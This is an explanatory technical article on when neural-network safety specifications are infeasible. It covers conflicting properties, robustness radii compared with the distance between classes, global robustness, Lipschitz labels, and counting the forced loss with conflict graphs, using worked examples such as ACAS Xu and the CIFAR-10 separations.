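# Safety specifications that contradict labeled data or each other

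## When no function can meet a specification

A safety specification for a neural network is a set of properties that the network must satisfy on every input they cover. Some specifications are infeasible, meaning that no function satisfies them, so no network can, regardless of its size or how long it trains. *Self-Correcting Neural Networks For Safe Classification* (Leino, Fromherz and colleagues, 2021) gives a small example in which a network reads a number x and scores two classes. One property requires class 1 to outscore class 0 whenever x is at most 0.5, and another requires class 0 to outscore class 1 whenever x is at least 0.5. Both properties cover x = 0.5, where no pair of scores can satisfy both.

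In a specification with many rules and hundreds of input dimensions, a point where requirements conflict is much harder to see, and researchers usually assume there is none. In *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) observe that researchers in both machine learning and verification take it for granted that a network can in theory meet the desired property. *Automated Repair of Neural Networks* (2022) describes repair as a search for new parameters that satisfy the property, "assuming such model exists". Wurm (2025) is an exception. *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* treats whether the rules contradict themselves as a separate question from whether the network obeys them. Written rules do conflict in practice. *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (2026) reports five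 confirmed inconsistencies in OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how OpenAI's models should behave.

### Networks, labels and properties

A neural network is a function from input vectors to output vectors. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a constant vector and applies a simple nonlinear function, often ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero (Bollig, 2026, *Verification of Neural Networks*). The network is the composition of its layers. A classifier outputs one score per class and predicts the class with the highest score. Labeled data are inputs paired with the answers the network should return. Training adjusts the weights to lower a loss, a number that measures how far the outputs are from the labels.

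Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2023), in *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks*, define a property as a pair: a set X of inputs and a set Y of permitted outputs. A network satisfies the property if its output lies in Y for every input in X. An input in X with an output outside Y is a counterexample, and verification means either finding one or proving that none exists. Repair changes the weights θ of a faulty network so as to

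minimise J(θ) subject to: the output at x lies in Y, for every x in X,

where J measures performance, for instance by the training loss.

The standard test case in this field is ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its networks take five measurements (the distance to an intruding aircraft, two angles and two speeds) and score five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. One property forbids "clear of conflict" as the top advisory when the intruder is directly ahead and getting closer. The property allows any of the other four advisories, and only the labels determine which is right.

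### Four reasons for failure

When a verifier finds a counterexample, the problem may be in the specification, the kind of network or the training, and the counterexample alone is not enough to tell which.

At x = 0.5 in the opening example, no function exists. Now shrink the first rule so that it covers only x strictly below 0.5. Every input falls under exactly one rule, and a function that jumps at 0.5 satisfies both. No continuous function does. Let g be the score of class 1 minus the score of class 0. Left of 0.5, g is positive, so continuity makes g(0.5) at least zero, while the second rule requires it to be negative. ReLU networks compute continuous functions, so they all fail. Take 0.5 out of the second rule too, and g(x) = 0.5 − x works perfectly well. One boundary point makes the difference between a contradiction, a specification that only discontinuous functions can meet and an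 easy task. (Continuity here concerns the scores. A classifier whose outputs are the classes themselves is continuous only if it is constant, as *A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* (2022) proves.)

The same difficulty arises in steering. *Policy Bifurcation in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zou, Lyu and colleagues, 2024) describes a vehicle that must get past an obstacle in the middle of the road. A continuous steering rule that goes left from the left side and right from the right side must go straight ahead from some position in between. Zou and colleagues tested this by driving a mobile robot towards a square obstacle at 0.3 metres per second. Under a continuous policy, the robot avoided the obstacle when it started from the sides but hit it when it started from the centre. Under a policy that could switch abruptly, it got past from every start. In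 simulation, the dangerous starting positions spanned less than a centimetre, so random tests would rarely find them. A continuous rule could avoid this obstacle by always passing on the same side, though its path would be longer. The impossibility theorem requires that the starting positions surround the obstacle and that the goal region does not.

Sometimes a continuous function meets the specification but the architecture cannot express it. Take the XOR function on two bits, with positive label at (0,1) and (1,0) and negative label at (0,0) and (1,1). A linear classifier predicts "positive" when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ ≥ b. The positive points require w₁ ≥ b and w₂ ≥ b, hence w₁ + w₂ ≥ 2b. The negative points require b > 0 and w₁ + w₂ < b. These cannot all hold, because 2b > b when b is positive. Yet points with opposite labels are at distance 1 from each other, and a small network with one hidden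 layer can separate them. Distance between classes does not guarantee that a linear classifier exists, so Bhattacharjee, Jha and Chaudhuri (2021), in *Sample Complexity of Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data*, use a stricter term, "linearly r-separable", for data on which some linear classifier gives the right class everywhere within distance r of every example. Even when a linear classifier can label the data accurately, a robustness requirement can rule out every linear classifier. *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features* (2022) constructs data that a linear classifier labels accurately and a nonlinear one labels robustly, and proves that no linear classifier is robust on them. Flexible networks are less limited. When the constraints are linear in the output and vary regularly with the input, *HardNet* (2024) shows that networks with the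 constraints built in can approximate any continuous target that satisfies them.

Finally, training may fail to find a suitable network even when one exists. Of the 45 ACAS Xu networks, 36 violated at least one safety property after standard training. Leino and colleagues report that another training method, ART, produced safe networks in all 36 cases, with a mean accuracy of 94.4 percent. They also report that their own method, which corrects a network's output at run time, made all 36 safe with no loss of accuracy. The test labels were the original networks' answers. So those specifications could be met. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) likewise argues that the difficulty of robust classification lies in learning classifiers that generalise, and stresses the amount of training data.

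A repair can fail because the model's architecture allows no solution or because the search misses one. An experiment by Boetius and colleagues separates the two cases. They repaired linear regression models used in database indexes, each of which had to keep its error within a bound. For such models, an exact solver finds the best repair whenever one exists. With an error bound of 100, the solver succeeded for 72 percent of the models, so the other 28 percent presumably have no linear solution. SpecRepair, an iterative method, succeeded for 58 percent, so it missed an existing solution for about 14 percent of the models. Loosening the bound to 150 raised the success rates to 97 percent for the solver and 94 percent for SpecRepair.

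A richer architecture fixes the XOR failure, and better training fixes the ACAS Xu one. Neither helps at x = 0.5, where the requirements contradict each other. Specifications that no continuous function can meet belong with contradictions when two regions with opposite requirements touch, because if the regions share even one point, no function of any kind can meet both requirements there.

### The test for pointwise properties

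A pointwise property restricts the output at one input at a time. Let Y(x) be the set of outputs that every property covering x permits. If a specification contains only pointwise properties, some function satisfies it exactly when Y(x) is nonempty for every x.

If f satisfies the specification, then f(x) is a member of Y(x) for every x, so no Y(x) is empty. Conversely, if every Y(x) has a member, we can define f by choosing one for each x. These choices can't conflict, because no property relates two inputs. With infinitely many inputs, making the choices relies on the axiom of choice, as Reynolds, Deters and colleagues (2015) point out in *On Counterexample Guided Quantifier Instantiation for Synthesis in CVC4*. They use the equivalence to generate programs from formal descriptions. They replace "some function f satisfies Q(x, f(x)) for all x" with "for every x some y satisfies Q(x, y)",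 which removes the unknown function from the problem. For example, suppose y must be at least x₁, at least x₂ and equal to one of the two. Every pair of integers has such a y, so the required function exists, and it is the maximum of x₁ and x₂.

There are infinitely many inputs, but Y(x) depends only on which properties apply to x. S properties therefore need at most 2^S − 1 checks, one for each combination that applies to some input. Checking only pairs of properties is not enough. For example, if five properties cover the same region of ACAS Xu inputs and each forbids a different advisory, any four leave one advisory available, but all five leave none.

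The same test applies to labels. *SyGuS Techniques in the Core of an SMT Solver* (2017) rewrites the fixed values f(0) = 1 and f(1) = 5 as the rules "if x is 0, the output is 1" and "if x is 1, the output is 5". A label then contradicts a safety property exactly when the labeled input is in the property's input set and the label is outside its permitted outputs. Robustness around labeled examples is also pointwise, since every input within the robustness radius of an example must receive that example's label. Two examples with different labels conflict when some input is within the radius of both.

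Passing the test does not guarantee that a continuous solution exists. One sufficient condition is that each Y(x) is closed and convex and that no permitted output disappears abruptly as the input changes. The jump at 0.5 violates the requirement that outputs not disappear abruptly. The obstacle violates convexity because, from the centre of the road, steering hard left and steering hard right are both safe but their average is not.

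### Relational properties

A relational property compares the outputs at two or more inputs. Bollig defines fairness as a relational property, requiring that any two applicants who differ only in sensitive features such as gender receive the same decision. Engineers already verify such properties in industrial systems. In *veriFIRE*, Refaeli, Swisa and colleagues (2026) check that an airborne wildfire detector's confidence does not fall as the target grows more intense, and that blur changes its response by no more than a set amount.

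The pointwise test is no longer sufficient here. If we keep the labels f(0) = 1 and f(1) = 5 and add the requirement that f never increases, each input on its own has a permitted output. But f(0) = 1 means that f(1) can be at most 1, and its label is 5, so no function satisfies both labels and the requirement.

A specification can also contradict the labels through a chain of unlabeled inputs. Izza and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*, use a toy data set with label 0 at the points 0, 0.3 and 0.4 and label 1 at 0.7 and 1. If any two inputs within 0.1 of each other must receive the same class, then class 0 at 0.4 forces class 0 at 0.5, then at 0.6, then at 0.7, where the label is 1. A smaller radius only makes the chain longer. Izza and Marques-Silva prove in general that, on real-valued inputs, no classifier that predicts more than one class is robust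 everywhere, at any radius. They infer that efforts to certify robustness are futile, but that conclusion is too strong when robustness is required only around labeled examples. With a radius of 0.1, the example at 0.4 fixes the class up to 0.5 and the example at 0.7 fixes it from 0.6, so the classifier can switch classes between 0.5 and 0.6.

### What a constant function satisfies

A function that returns the same output for every input is robust in this relational sense because its class never changes, and monotone because its output never falls. It also treats similar people alike. In *Fairness Through Awareness*, Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) formalise equal treatment by requiring that the probabilities of each outcome for two people differ by no more than the distance between those people. They note that giving everyone the same probabilities always meets this condition.

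These requirements all have the form "if two inputs are related by R, their outputs must be related by S", where S is "equal", "no greater than" or "close to". Any output has each of these relations to itself, so a constant function satisfies all such requirements at once. A wildfire detector that gave every image the same confidence would pass both of the checks above but would be useless.

Requirements of this form therefore become contradictory only when something else rules out constant functions. Labels can do this, as in the examples with 1 and 5 and with 0.4 and 0.7, and so can bounds on the output. For example, if the detector's confidence must be at least 0.9 for a faint fire but at most 0.5 for the same scene at glare intensity, to suppress false alarms, then it cannot also be monotone. Sometimes it is enough to require that the output vary, as in Izza and Marques-Silva's theorem.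 *Strict* monotonicity already includes this requirement, because it requires some outputs to be greater than others, and a constant function's outputs are all equal.

The best classifier also depends on how robustness is defined. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) compares two definitions as the permitted change to an input grows to cover the whole input space. The best classifier becomes a constant if robustness means that the prediction must not change, but it remains the true labeling function if robustness means that the prediction must match the true label at each changed input.

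### Labels as constraints and labels as a loss

Whether a conflict with the labels makes a problem infeasible depends on how the labels are used. In the earlier example, with f(0) = 1, f(1) = 5 and "f never increases", there is no solution if the labels are hard constraints. If the labels are in the loss instead, there is always a solution, but it has an error that no training can remove. The size of that error depends on the loss function as well as on the conflict. Under squared loss, the minimum is 4 + 4 = 8, reached by predicting 3 at both inputs. Under absolute loss, the minimum is 4, reached by any constant from 1 to 5.

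The repair problem in Boetius and colleagues treats the specification as a hard constraint and includes the labels through J, so it has a solution whenever some setting of the weights satisfies the specification alone. Dwork and colleagues do the same for fairness, with equal treatment as the constraint and the wishes of the company that classifies people as the loss. A constant function always satisfies their constraint, so their problem always has a solution, and a conflict reduces the company's utility instead. Treating labels as hard constraints makes more sense where the labels are authoritative. The ACAS Xu networks compress a lookup table of advisories, and an engineer would want to know before training starts if that table conflicts with a safety property.

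The unavoidable error can be large. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) constructs a classification task in which any classifier with at least 99 percent ordinary accuracy has at most 19 percent accuracy under small adversarial changes to the input. For classifiers with at least 96 percent ordinary accuracy, the limit is 76 percent. Both limits follow from the distribution of the data, so more training examples would not raise them.

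## Robustness radii too large for the distance between classes

For robustness around labeled examples with real-valued inputs, the pointwise test reduces to comparing the robustness radius ε with δ/2, where δ is the smallest distance between two examples with different labels.

### The half-distance condition

Let a and b be examples with different labels, at distance δ from each other. Their midpoint, (a + b)/2, is at distance δ/2 from both. If the robustness radius ε is at least δ/2, the midpoint lies in the closed ball of radius ε (all inputs at distance ε or less) around each example, so it would need both labels. With examples at 0 and 1 and a radius of 0.5, the input 0.5 would need both labels. Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, prove the equivalent statement that if a classifier is robust with radius ε at two points and gives them different classes,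 the points are more than 2ε apart.

If ε is below δ/2, a suitable classifier always exists. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, build one from distances. For each class, measure the distance from the input to the nearest member of that class, then predict the class for which this distance is smallest. (For a finite list of examples, this is the nearest-neighbour rule.) Now let x be a labeled example and x′ any input within ε of it. The distance from x′ to the class of x is at most ε, because x itself belongs to that class. Any example z of another class is at least δ away from x, so by the triangle inequality

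‖x′ − z‖ ≥ ‖x − z‖ − ‖x − x′‖ ≥ δ − ε.

When ε < δ/2, the right-hand side is greater than ε. The class of x is therefore strictly the nearest, and the prediction is correct throughout the ball.

Checking pairs of examples is enough to cover the whole data set, because each example permits a single class and two different classes exclude each other. Checking pairs was not enough for the five ACAS Xu properties that each forbid one advisory.

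Yang and colleagues' own proof is slightly different and uses Lipschitz functions. A function is L-Lipschitz if moving the input by a distance t changes the output by at most L·t. They assume that classes are at least 2r apart, score each class by its distance from the input divided by r, and predict the class with the lowest score. Each score is 1/r-Lipschitz. At a labeled example, the correct class scores 0 and every other class scores at least 2. Moving by at most r changes each score by at most 1, so the correct score stays at or below 1 and the others stay at or above 1. If two classes are exactly 2r apart, their scores tie at the midpoint between their closest examples, and no tie-breaking rule can satisfy both examples. The theorem therefore needs classes to be more than 2r apart, or balls that exclude their boundary.

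The Lipschitz approach also gives a practical way to certify a network's robustness. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) gives the general formula. If the scores are L-Lipschitz, the predicted class cannot change within a radius equal to the gap between the two highest scores divided by cL, where c is 2 when distances are measured by the largest change in any coordinate and √2 for Euclidean distance. Suppose the nearest-class rule uses the first kind of distance, and each class's score is minus the distance to it. Then L is 1 and the gap at a labeled example is at least δ, so the formula gives a radius of at least δ/2, the most that any classifier could achieve at the two closest examples.

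A ReLU network can implement this rule. Fu, Wang and colleagues recall in *REGLO* that ReLU networks can represent every continuous function made of finitely many linear pieces. The distance to a finite set of examples is such a function when it is measured by the largest coordinate difference. Euclidean distance is curved, so a network can only approximate it. Within the robustness radius, however, the distance to the correct class is smaller than the distance to any other class by at least δ − 2ε, so an approximation error below half that amount leaves the prediction unchanged.

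### Exact equality, and inputs on a grid

At ε = δ/2, the answer depends on whether the balls are closed or open. Closed balls around the two nearest examples from different classes share the midpoint, so no function can label both balls correctly. Open balls, which exclude points at distance exactly ε, do not overlap, and the nearest-class rule labels them correctly. Kim, Moon and Yun (2025) show in *The Cost of Robustness* that a continuous function still fails on open balls if its output must equal the label. It would have to be 1 throughout one ball and 2 throughout the other, so by continuity it would have to take both values at the midpoint. A classifier that compares continuous scores can still succeed because its scores can tie at the midpoint.

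The midpoint may not exist when inputs are restricted to a grid. Digital images usually store each pixel as one of 256 levels. Suppose two images with different labels differ only in one pixel, by 15 levels, and the radius is 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1, a common choice that equals 7.9 levels. The two balls overlap as regions of real numbers, because 15 is less than 15.8. But a pixel can only change by whole levels, so each image can move at most 7 levels toward the other, 14 in total, and no actual image lies in both balls. A verifier that treats the balls as continuous regions could still report a violation at an input that no image file can contain.

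The nearest-class proof uses only the triangle inequality, so ε < δ/2 is sufficient for a robust classifier to exist on any grid. If ε ≥ δ, the specification is always contradictory, because one labeled example lies inside the other's ball. If δ/2 ≤ ε < δ, the specification is contradictory only when some permitted input lies within ε of both examples. *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* (2025) proves that, for a broad class of activation functions, whenever a robust classifier exists on a grid of floating-point inputs, some neural network makes exactly the same predictions. A simple form of verification that tracks an interval of possible values through each layer can then prove that the network is robust.

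### Separations in image data

Yang and colleagues measured the separation between classes in four image data sets: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs), SVHN (house numbers) and Restricted ImageNet (photographs from a subset of ImageNet's classes). They defined the distance between two images as the largest difference in any pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. They repeated the measurement with randomly assigned labels.

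| Data set | Usual radius ε | Smallest distance between training examples with different labels (δ) | Limit on the radius (δ/2) | Smallest distance from a test example to a training example with another label | δ with random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.369 | 0.812 | 0.231 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.106 | 0.220 | 0.125 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.047 | 0.110 | 0.012 |
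| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.090 | 0.224 | 0.000 |

All four training sets permit the usual radii. SVHN has the smallest margin, with a limit about one and a half times the radius in use. The figures for SVHN and Restricted ImageNet hold only after Yang and colleagues excluded a handful of noisy images and duplicates with two different labels. One such duplicate pair makes δ zero, which rules out every radius and makes the full specification infeasible even if the other 73,000 images are fine. Removing very few examples may be enough to make it feasible.

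A dataset can pass the test even if its labels make no sense. With random labels, δ is 0.231 on MNIST and 0.125 on CIFAR-10, both still more than twice the usual radius. So some classifier assigns meaningless labels to all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images and is perfectly robust around each one, though it would be useless on any new image.

The measurements therefore cannot show that robust and accurate classification of unseen images is possible. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem concerns everything the data source can produce, while the table describes finite samples. They argue that any close pairs with different labels must be rare in the source, because no test image is close to a training image of another class. To show that networks can reach the theoretical solution, they trained some with access to the test images. On CIFAR-10, the network classified every test image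 correctly and resisted attack on 99.99 percent of them; on SVHN, it resisted attack on 99.90 percent. The attacks may have missed some harmful changes, so these percentages are upper limits on robustness.

Adversarial training, which trains a network on worst-case changes to its inputs, produced a CIFAR-10 network that withstood attack on about 93 percent of the training images but only 43.5 percent of the test images. The radius was the same for both sets and created no contradiction, so the gap was a failure to generalise.

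Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off between robustness and accuracy is not intrinsic to image classification. This is consistent with the theoretical example in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, where accuracy forces low robustness, because the classes in that example overlap and its bound applies only to larger radii. But their conclusion assumes that the samples represent the data source, and robustness can be hard to learn even when the classes are clearly separated. Bhattacharjee and colleagues studied data with d input dimensions that some linear classifier separates with exactly the required margin. For any learning algorithm, there is a data source of this kind on which the expected robust error is at least of order d/n after n training examples, while the ordinary error can fall as 1/n. The difference is large when d is in the thousands. If the classes are further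 apart than the radius requires, the robust error no longer depends on d and also falls as 1/n. Robustness is therefore easier to learn when the specified radius is well below the limit.

### The choice of norm

The half-distance condition has the same form in every norm, but δ changes with the norm, and so can the pair of examples that sets it. For example, two 784-pixel images (the size used in MNIST) with different labels might differ by 0.1 in every pixel, while another such pair differs by 0.8 in a single pixel. The distances are 0.1 and 0.8 when measured by the largest change in any pixel, and 2.8 and 0.8 in Euclidean distance. A largest-change radius of 0.06 therefore makes only the first pair contradictory, while a Euclidean radius of 0.5 makes only the second pair contradictory.

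Separations measured in one norm therefore give limited information about separations in another. Euclidean distance is never smaller than the largest difference in any single coordinate, so MNIST's value of 0.737 guarantees that Euclidean radii below 0.369 are feasible. Leino and colleagues train on MNIST with a Euclidean radius of 1.58, which requires examples with different labels to be more than 3.16 apart. The table doesn't show whether they are, so checking this requires repeating the nearest-neighbour search with Euclidean distances.

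### What robustness costs in parameters

If the radius is below the limit, a network can fit the labels robustly, but it may have to be large. Kim and colleagues studied how many parameters a ReLU network needs to robustly fit N labeled examples with d input dimensions. The number depends on the ratio ρ = 2ε/δ, the radius as a share of its limit. (Their formula looks different because they define separation as half the distance between classes.) They prove the following upper bounds for Euclidean distance, leaving out logarithmic factors and the parameters that connect the input to the network.

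| Radius as a share of the limit (ρ) | Parameters that suffice |
|---|---|
| up to 1/(5N√d) | √N |
| from there to 1/(5√d) | N · d^(1/4) · ρ^(1/2), with an arbitrarily small error |
| from there to 1 | N · d² · ρ⁴ |

In the first regime, robustly memorising N arbitrary labels takes about √N parameters, the same as memorising them without robustness. The construction projects the data down to roughly log N dimensions, divides that space into cells and looks up a label for each cell. The balls are small enough for each to fit well inside a single cell. In the second regime, some balls cross cell boundaries. A ReLU network's output is continuous and cannot jump from one label to another at a boundary, so the network may misclassify a thin slice of a ball. The slice can be made arbitrarily thin, and adding units with abrupt steps eliminates the error.

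The third regime covers nearly every radius of practical interest. For a dataset the size of CIFAR-10, with 50,000 training images of 3,072 numbers each, it begins at about 0.4 percent of the limit. The fourth power comes from the projection. Reducing d dimensions to m shrinks the distances between examples by a factor of about √(m/d) but does not shrink the balls. To keep the balls apart, m must grow in proportion to ρ²d. The parameter count of a layer of that width is proportional to m², so it grows with ρ⁴.

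Kim and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the number of neurons in the first layer. In their example, the origin has one label, and the d points e₁, …, e_d, each with one coordinate equal to 1 and the rest 0, have the other. Here δ = 1, so the radius is ρ/2. A first layer with m neurons multiplies the input by a matrix W with m rows. If W maps two inputs to the same vector, the network gives them the same output, so W must not map the difference between an input near e_j and an input near the origin to zero. These differences fill a ball of radius ρ around e_j. The vectors that W does map to zero form a subspace of dimension at least d − m, and the squared distances from e₁, …, e_d to a subspace of dimension d − m add up to m. At least one of the points is therefore within √(m/d) of the subspace, so ρ can be at most √(m/d) and m must be at least ρ²d.

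With 3,072 input dimensions, robustness at half the maximum radius requires at least 768 neurons in the first layer for this data set, and robustness at 90 percent of the maximum requires at least 2,489. The requirement is stricter when the radius is measured by the largest change in any coordinate. Above half the maximum radius, some data sets then require at least as many first-layer neurons as input dimensions, if there are more examples than dimensions.

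As ε approaches δ/2, the number of parameters needed levels off at no more than about N·d². In the worst case, ignoring constants and logarithms, data of CIFAR-10's size would need at least about 10⁷ parameters near the limit, and about 5 × 10¹¹ would suffice. Real images may need far fewer. Still, a network that is too small could explain a training failure just below δ/2, but not one above it, where no network of any size can meet the specification.

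### Robustness at every input

Global robustness requires any two inputs within ε of each other to receive the same class, whether or not they are near a labeled example. Izza and Marques-Silva proved that only constant classifiers satisfy it on real-valued inputs. When the domain contains the straight line between any two inputs a and b, this follows from dividing the line into steps no longer than ε. The class cannot change at any step, so a and b have the same class.

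For other connected domains, let R be the set of inputs that such steps can reach from a. Every input within ε of a member of R also belongs to R, so R and the rest of the domain are at least ε apart. A connected domain cannot be split into two nonempty parts separated by a positive distance. Since R contains a, it must be the whole domain.

Two MNIST images differ by at most 1 in each pixel, so a chain of only ten steps of 0.1 connects any 3 to any 8. Storing pixels as whole levels breaks the chain only if the radius is smaller than one level, and then no two different images are close enough for the requirement to apply. Categorical inputs break the chain because no small step leads from one category to another. Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, point out that two earlier verification methods relied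 on categorical inputs. Those methods compare only inputs with the same categorical values, and a network can pass only if changing the continuous inputs alone never changes its class.

*Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (2024) shows that two classes can coexist under global robustness if they are separated by a strip of width ε where they tie and either answer counts as correct. In its example, a function gives both classes a score of exactly 1/2 on an interval of length 1. The paper calls such functions "very artificial", and training is unlikely to produce them by accident.

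Abstention achieves the same thing deliberately. Leino and colleagues add an output that means "no answer" and require only that two inputs within ε of each other never receive two different ordinary classes. Their networks, called GloRo Nets, compute the extra output from the scores. Let j be the predicted class, y_i the score of class i and K_i a bound on how fast that score can change. The score for abstaining at radius r is the largest value, over all classes i other than j, of

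y_i + (K_i + K_j) · r.

This is the highest score that any other class could reach, relative to class j, if both scores changed as much as possible in favour of the other class. If y_j is still higher, no input change of size r can alter the predicted class, and the network outputs j. Otherwise it abstains.

Using r = ε/2 is enough for global robustness at distance ε, again because of the midpoint. If two inputs at most ε apart received different ordinary answers, the original classifier would be robust with radius ε/2 at both, so it would have to assign both classes to their midpoint. The factor of two matters when comparing papers, because global robustness at ε in this sense corresponds to a robustness radius of only ε/2 around each answered input.

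A network that always abstains satisfies the definition, so training has to rule this out through the labels, which never give abstaining as the correct answer. In Leino and colleagues' MNIST experiment with a radius of 1.58, 63 percent of the test images were classified correctly with a proof of robustness. They also prove that if local bounds can certify a finite set of points, another classifier exists for which a single bound over the whole input space certifies the same points, though they caution that training may not find it. The guarantee also requires K_i to be a true upper bound. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, found that earlier implementations could certify outputs wrongly in some circumstances, partly because they estimated the bound with approximate methods. Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement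 and proved its code correct.

Athavale and colleagues restrict the requirement to inputs that the network classifies with high confidence, where confidence is the highest of the class probabilities computed from the network's scores. If the confidence at x exceeds a threshold κ, every input within ε of x must have the same class. The class can still change near a boundary between classes, where the network may be uncertain. On a network that rates credit risk from the German Credit data, they found counterexamples for thresholds below 0.7 and proved robustness above 0.75. For three other small networks, they proved robustness at all thresholds above 0.5. Those results may be less impressive than they look, because with two classes, confidence exceeds 0.5 everywhere except at exact ties. A threshold close to 0.5 therefore brings back almost the unconditional requirement, and the class can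 then hardly vary with the continuous inputs. *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* (2024) computes the smallest threshold above which a network is globally robust.

Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, weaken the condition further by requiring agreement only when both inputs exceed the threshold. Their example is a network that scores two classes as x and 0, so the class changes at x = 0. Its confidence reaches 0.75 about 1.1 away from that point on either side. Confident inputs with different classes are therefore at least about 2.2 apart, and the network passes the weaker condition with ε = 1.5. It fails the stronger one because x = 1.1 is confident, while x = −0.4, exactly 1.5 away, has the other class at low confidence. The weaker condition makes sense where the system discards uncertain answers or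 passes them to a person. Their tool can verify networks with 500 neurons in a layer, whereas the earlier method handled about 15 neurons.

A classifier can satisfy either condition trivially by always having low confidence, just as it can by always abstaining. On a bounded domain, dividing all scores by a large enough number lowers the confidence below any threshold above 1/k, where k is the number of classes, without changing any predicted class. A proof of confidence-based robustness is therefore informative only when reported with the share of realistic inputs whose confidence exceeds the threshold.

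### Numerical outputs

When the output is a number, it can change gradually, so a requirement on all inputs need not force a constant. The natural form of robustness is a Lipschitz condition: for all inputs x and x′, |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L‖x − x′‖. Labels y₁, …, y_N at the points x₁, …, x_N are compatible with it exactly when every pair satisfies

|y_i − y_j| ≤ L‖x_i − x_j‖.

The pairwise condition is necessary because it applies the requirement to the labeled points themselves. As with classes, it is also sufficient. The McShane extension defines f(x) as the smallest of the values y_i + L‖x − x_i‖ over all examples i. Each of these expressions is L-Lipschitz, so their minimum is too. At x_j, the expression for i = j equals y_j, and the pairwise condition guarantees that no other expression is lower, so f(x_j) = y_j.

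If some pairs fail, the same construction gives the smallest possible worst-case error, which is half of the largest excess |y_i − y_j| − L‖x_i − x_j‖. For labels 0 and 5 at distance 1 with L = 3, the excess is 2, so any function that satisfies the requirement misses at least one label by 1 or more. Predicting 1 and 4 achieves this minimum.

Fu and colleagues use a version with fixed steps, in which a change of at most r in the input may alter the output by at most t. Two examples at distance D are ⌈D/r⌉ steps apart (D/r rounded up), so if the domain contains the line between them, their labels can differ by at most t · ⌈D/r⌉. If r = 0.1 and t = 0.3, the labels of two examples at distance 1 can differ by at most 3, so the labels 0 and 5 are again impossible. This condition is also sufficient when every pair meets it, which can be shown by replacing L‖x − x_i‖ with t · ⌈‖x − x_i‖/r⌉ in the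 construction above.

The repair method of Fu and colleagues looks for the smallest change to the last layer's weights that makes a network satisfy such a property, and it finds a repair whenever one exists. A repair always exists, because setting those weights to zero makes the output constant, which satisfies the property. But if the labels violate the pairwise condition, the repaired network cannot match all of them.

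## Counting the labeled examples that must be given up

The half-distance condition depends only on the closest pair of examples with different labels, so its result is the same whether one pair conflicts or half the dataset does. The forced loss distinguishes these cases because it is the smallest share of examples that any classifier can get wrong somewhere within the radius. Comparing it with a trained network's loss shows how much of that loss comes from the specification.

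### The conflict graph

The forced loss can be computed from the conflict graph, which has one point for each labeled example. An edge joins two examples with different labels if some permitted input lies within ε of both. For real-valued inputs, this means the two examples are at most 2ε apart.

No classifier can be correct throughout the balls at both ends of an edge, so it must give up at least one end of every edge. The examples it gives up therefore form a vertex cover, a set of points that touches every edge. Giving up any vertex cover is also enough, because no input then lies within the radius of two remaining examples with different labels, and a classifier can return the one label that applies. The forced loss is therefore the size of the smallest vertex cover divided by the number of examples.

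With two classes, every edge joins examples from different classes, so the graph is bipartite and the problem is easy. A matching is a set of edges that share no endpoints. A vertex cover must include a different example for each edge in a matching, so it is never smaller than the matching. By König's theorem, the smallest vertex cover and the largest matching in a bipartite graph have the same size. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification*, find the largest matching with the Hopcroft–Karp algorithm, whose running time grows as m√n for n examples and m edges.

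*Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019) reaches the same result with a method that also covers continuous distributions. The method pairs members of one class with members of the other and gives each pair a score of 0 if its members conflict and 1 if they do not. If the classes have equal weight and C is the lowest possible average score, the forced loss is (1 − C)/2. For example, suppose each class has 2,000 images and the lowest-scoring pairing contains 500 conflicting pairs. Then C is 0.75 and the forced loss is 12.5 percent, or 500 of the 4,000 images.

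### Five points on a line

Suppose five equally weighted examples lie at 0 (class A), 1.0 (B), 1.6 (A), 3.0 (B) and 3.4 (B). The closest pair with different labels is 1.0 and 1.6, which are 0.6 apart, so any radius below 0.3 causes no conflict.

| Radius | Edges (pairs at distance 2ε or less) | Largest matching | Smallest vertex cover | Forced loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.3 | none | none | none | 0% |
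| 0.6 | 0–1.0, 1.0–1.6 | 0–1.0 | 1.0 | 20% |
| 0.75 | 0–1.0, 1.0–1.6, 1.6–3.0 | 0–1.0, 1.6–3.0 | 0 and 1.6 | 40% |

At radius 0.6, both edges include the example at 1.0, so giving up that example removes both conflicts. A classifier that predicts A below 2.3 and B above it is correct throughout the other four balls. At radius 0.75, the new edge between 1.6 and 3.0 shares no endpoint with the edge between 0 and 1.0, so a second example must also be given up. Always predicting B achieves this minimum of two. It gets only the two A examples wrong at any radius, so the forced loss never exceeds 40 percent.

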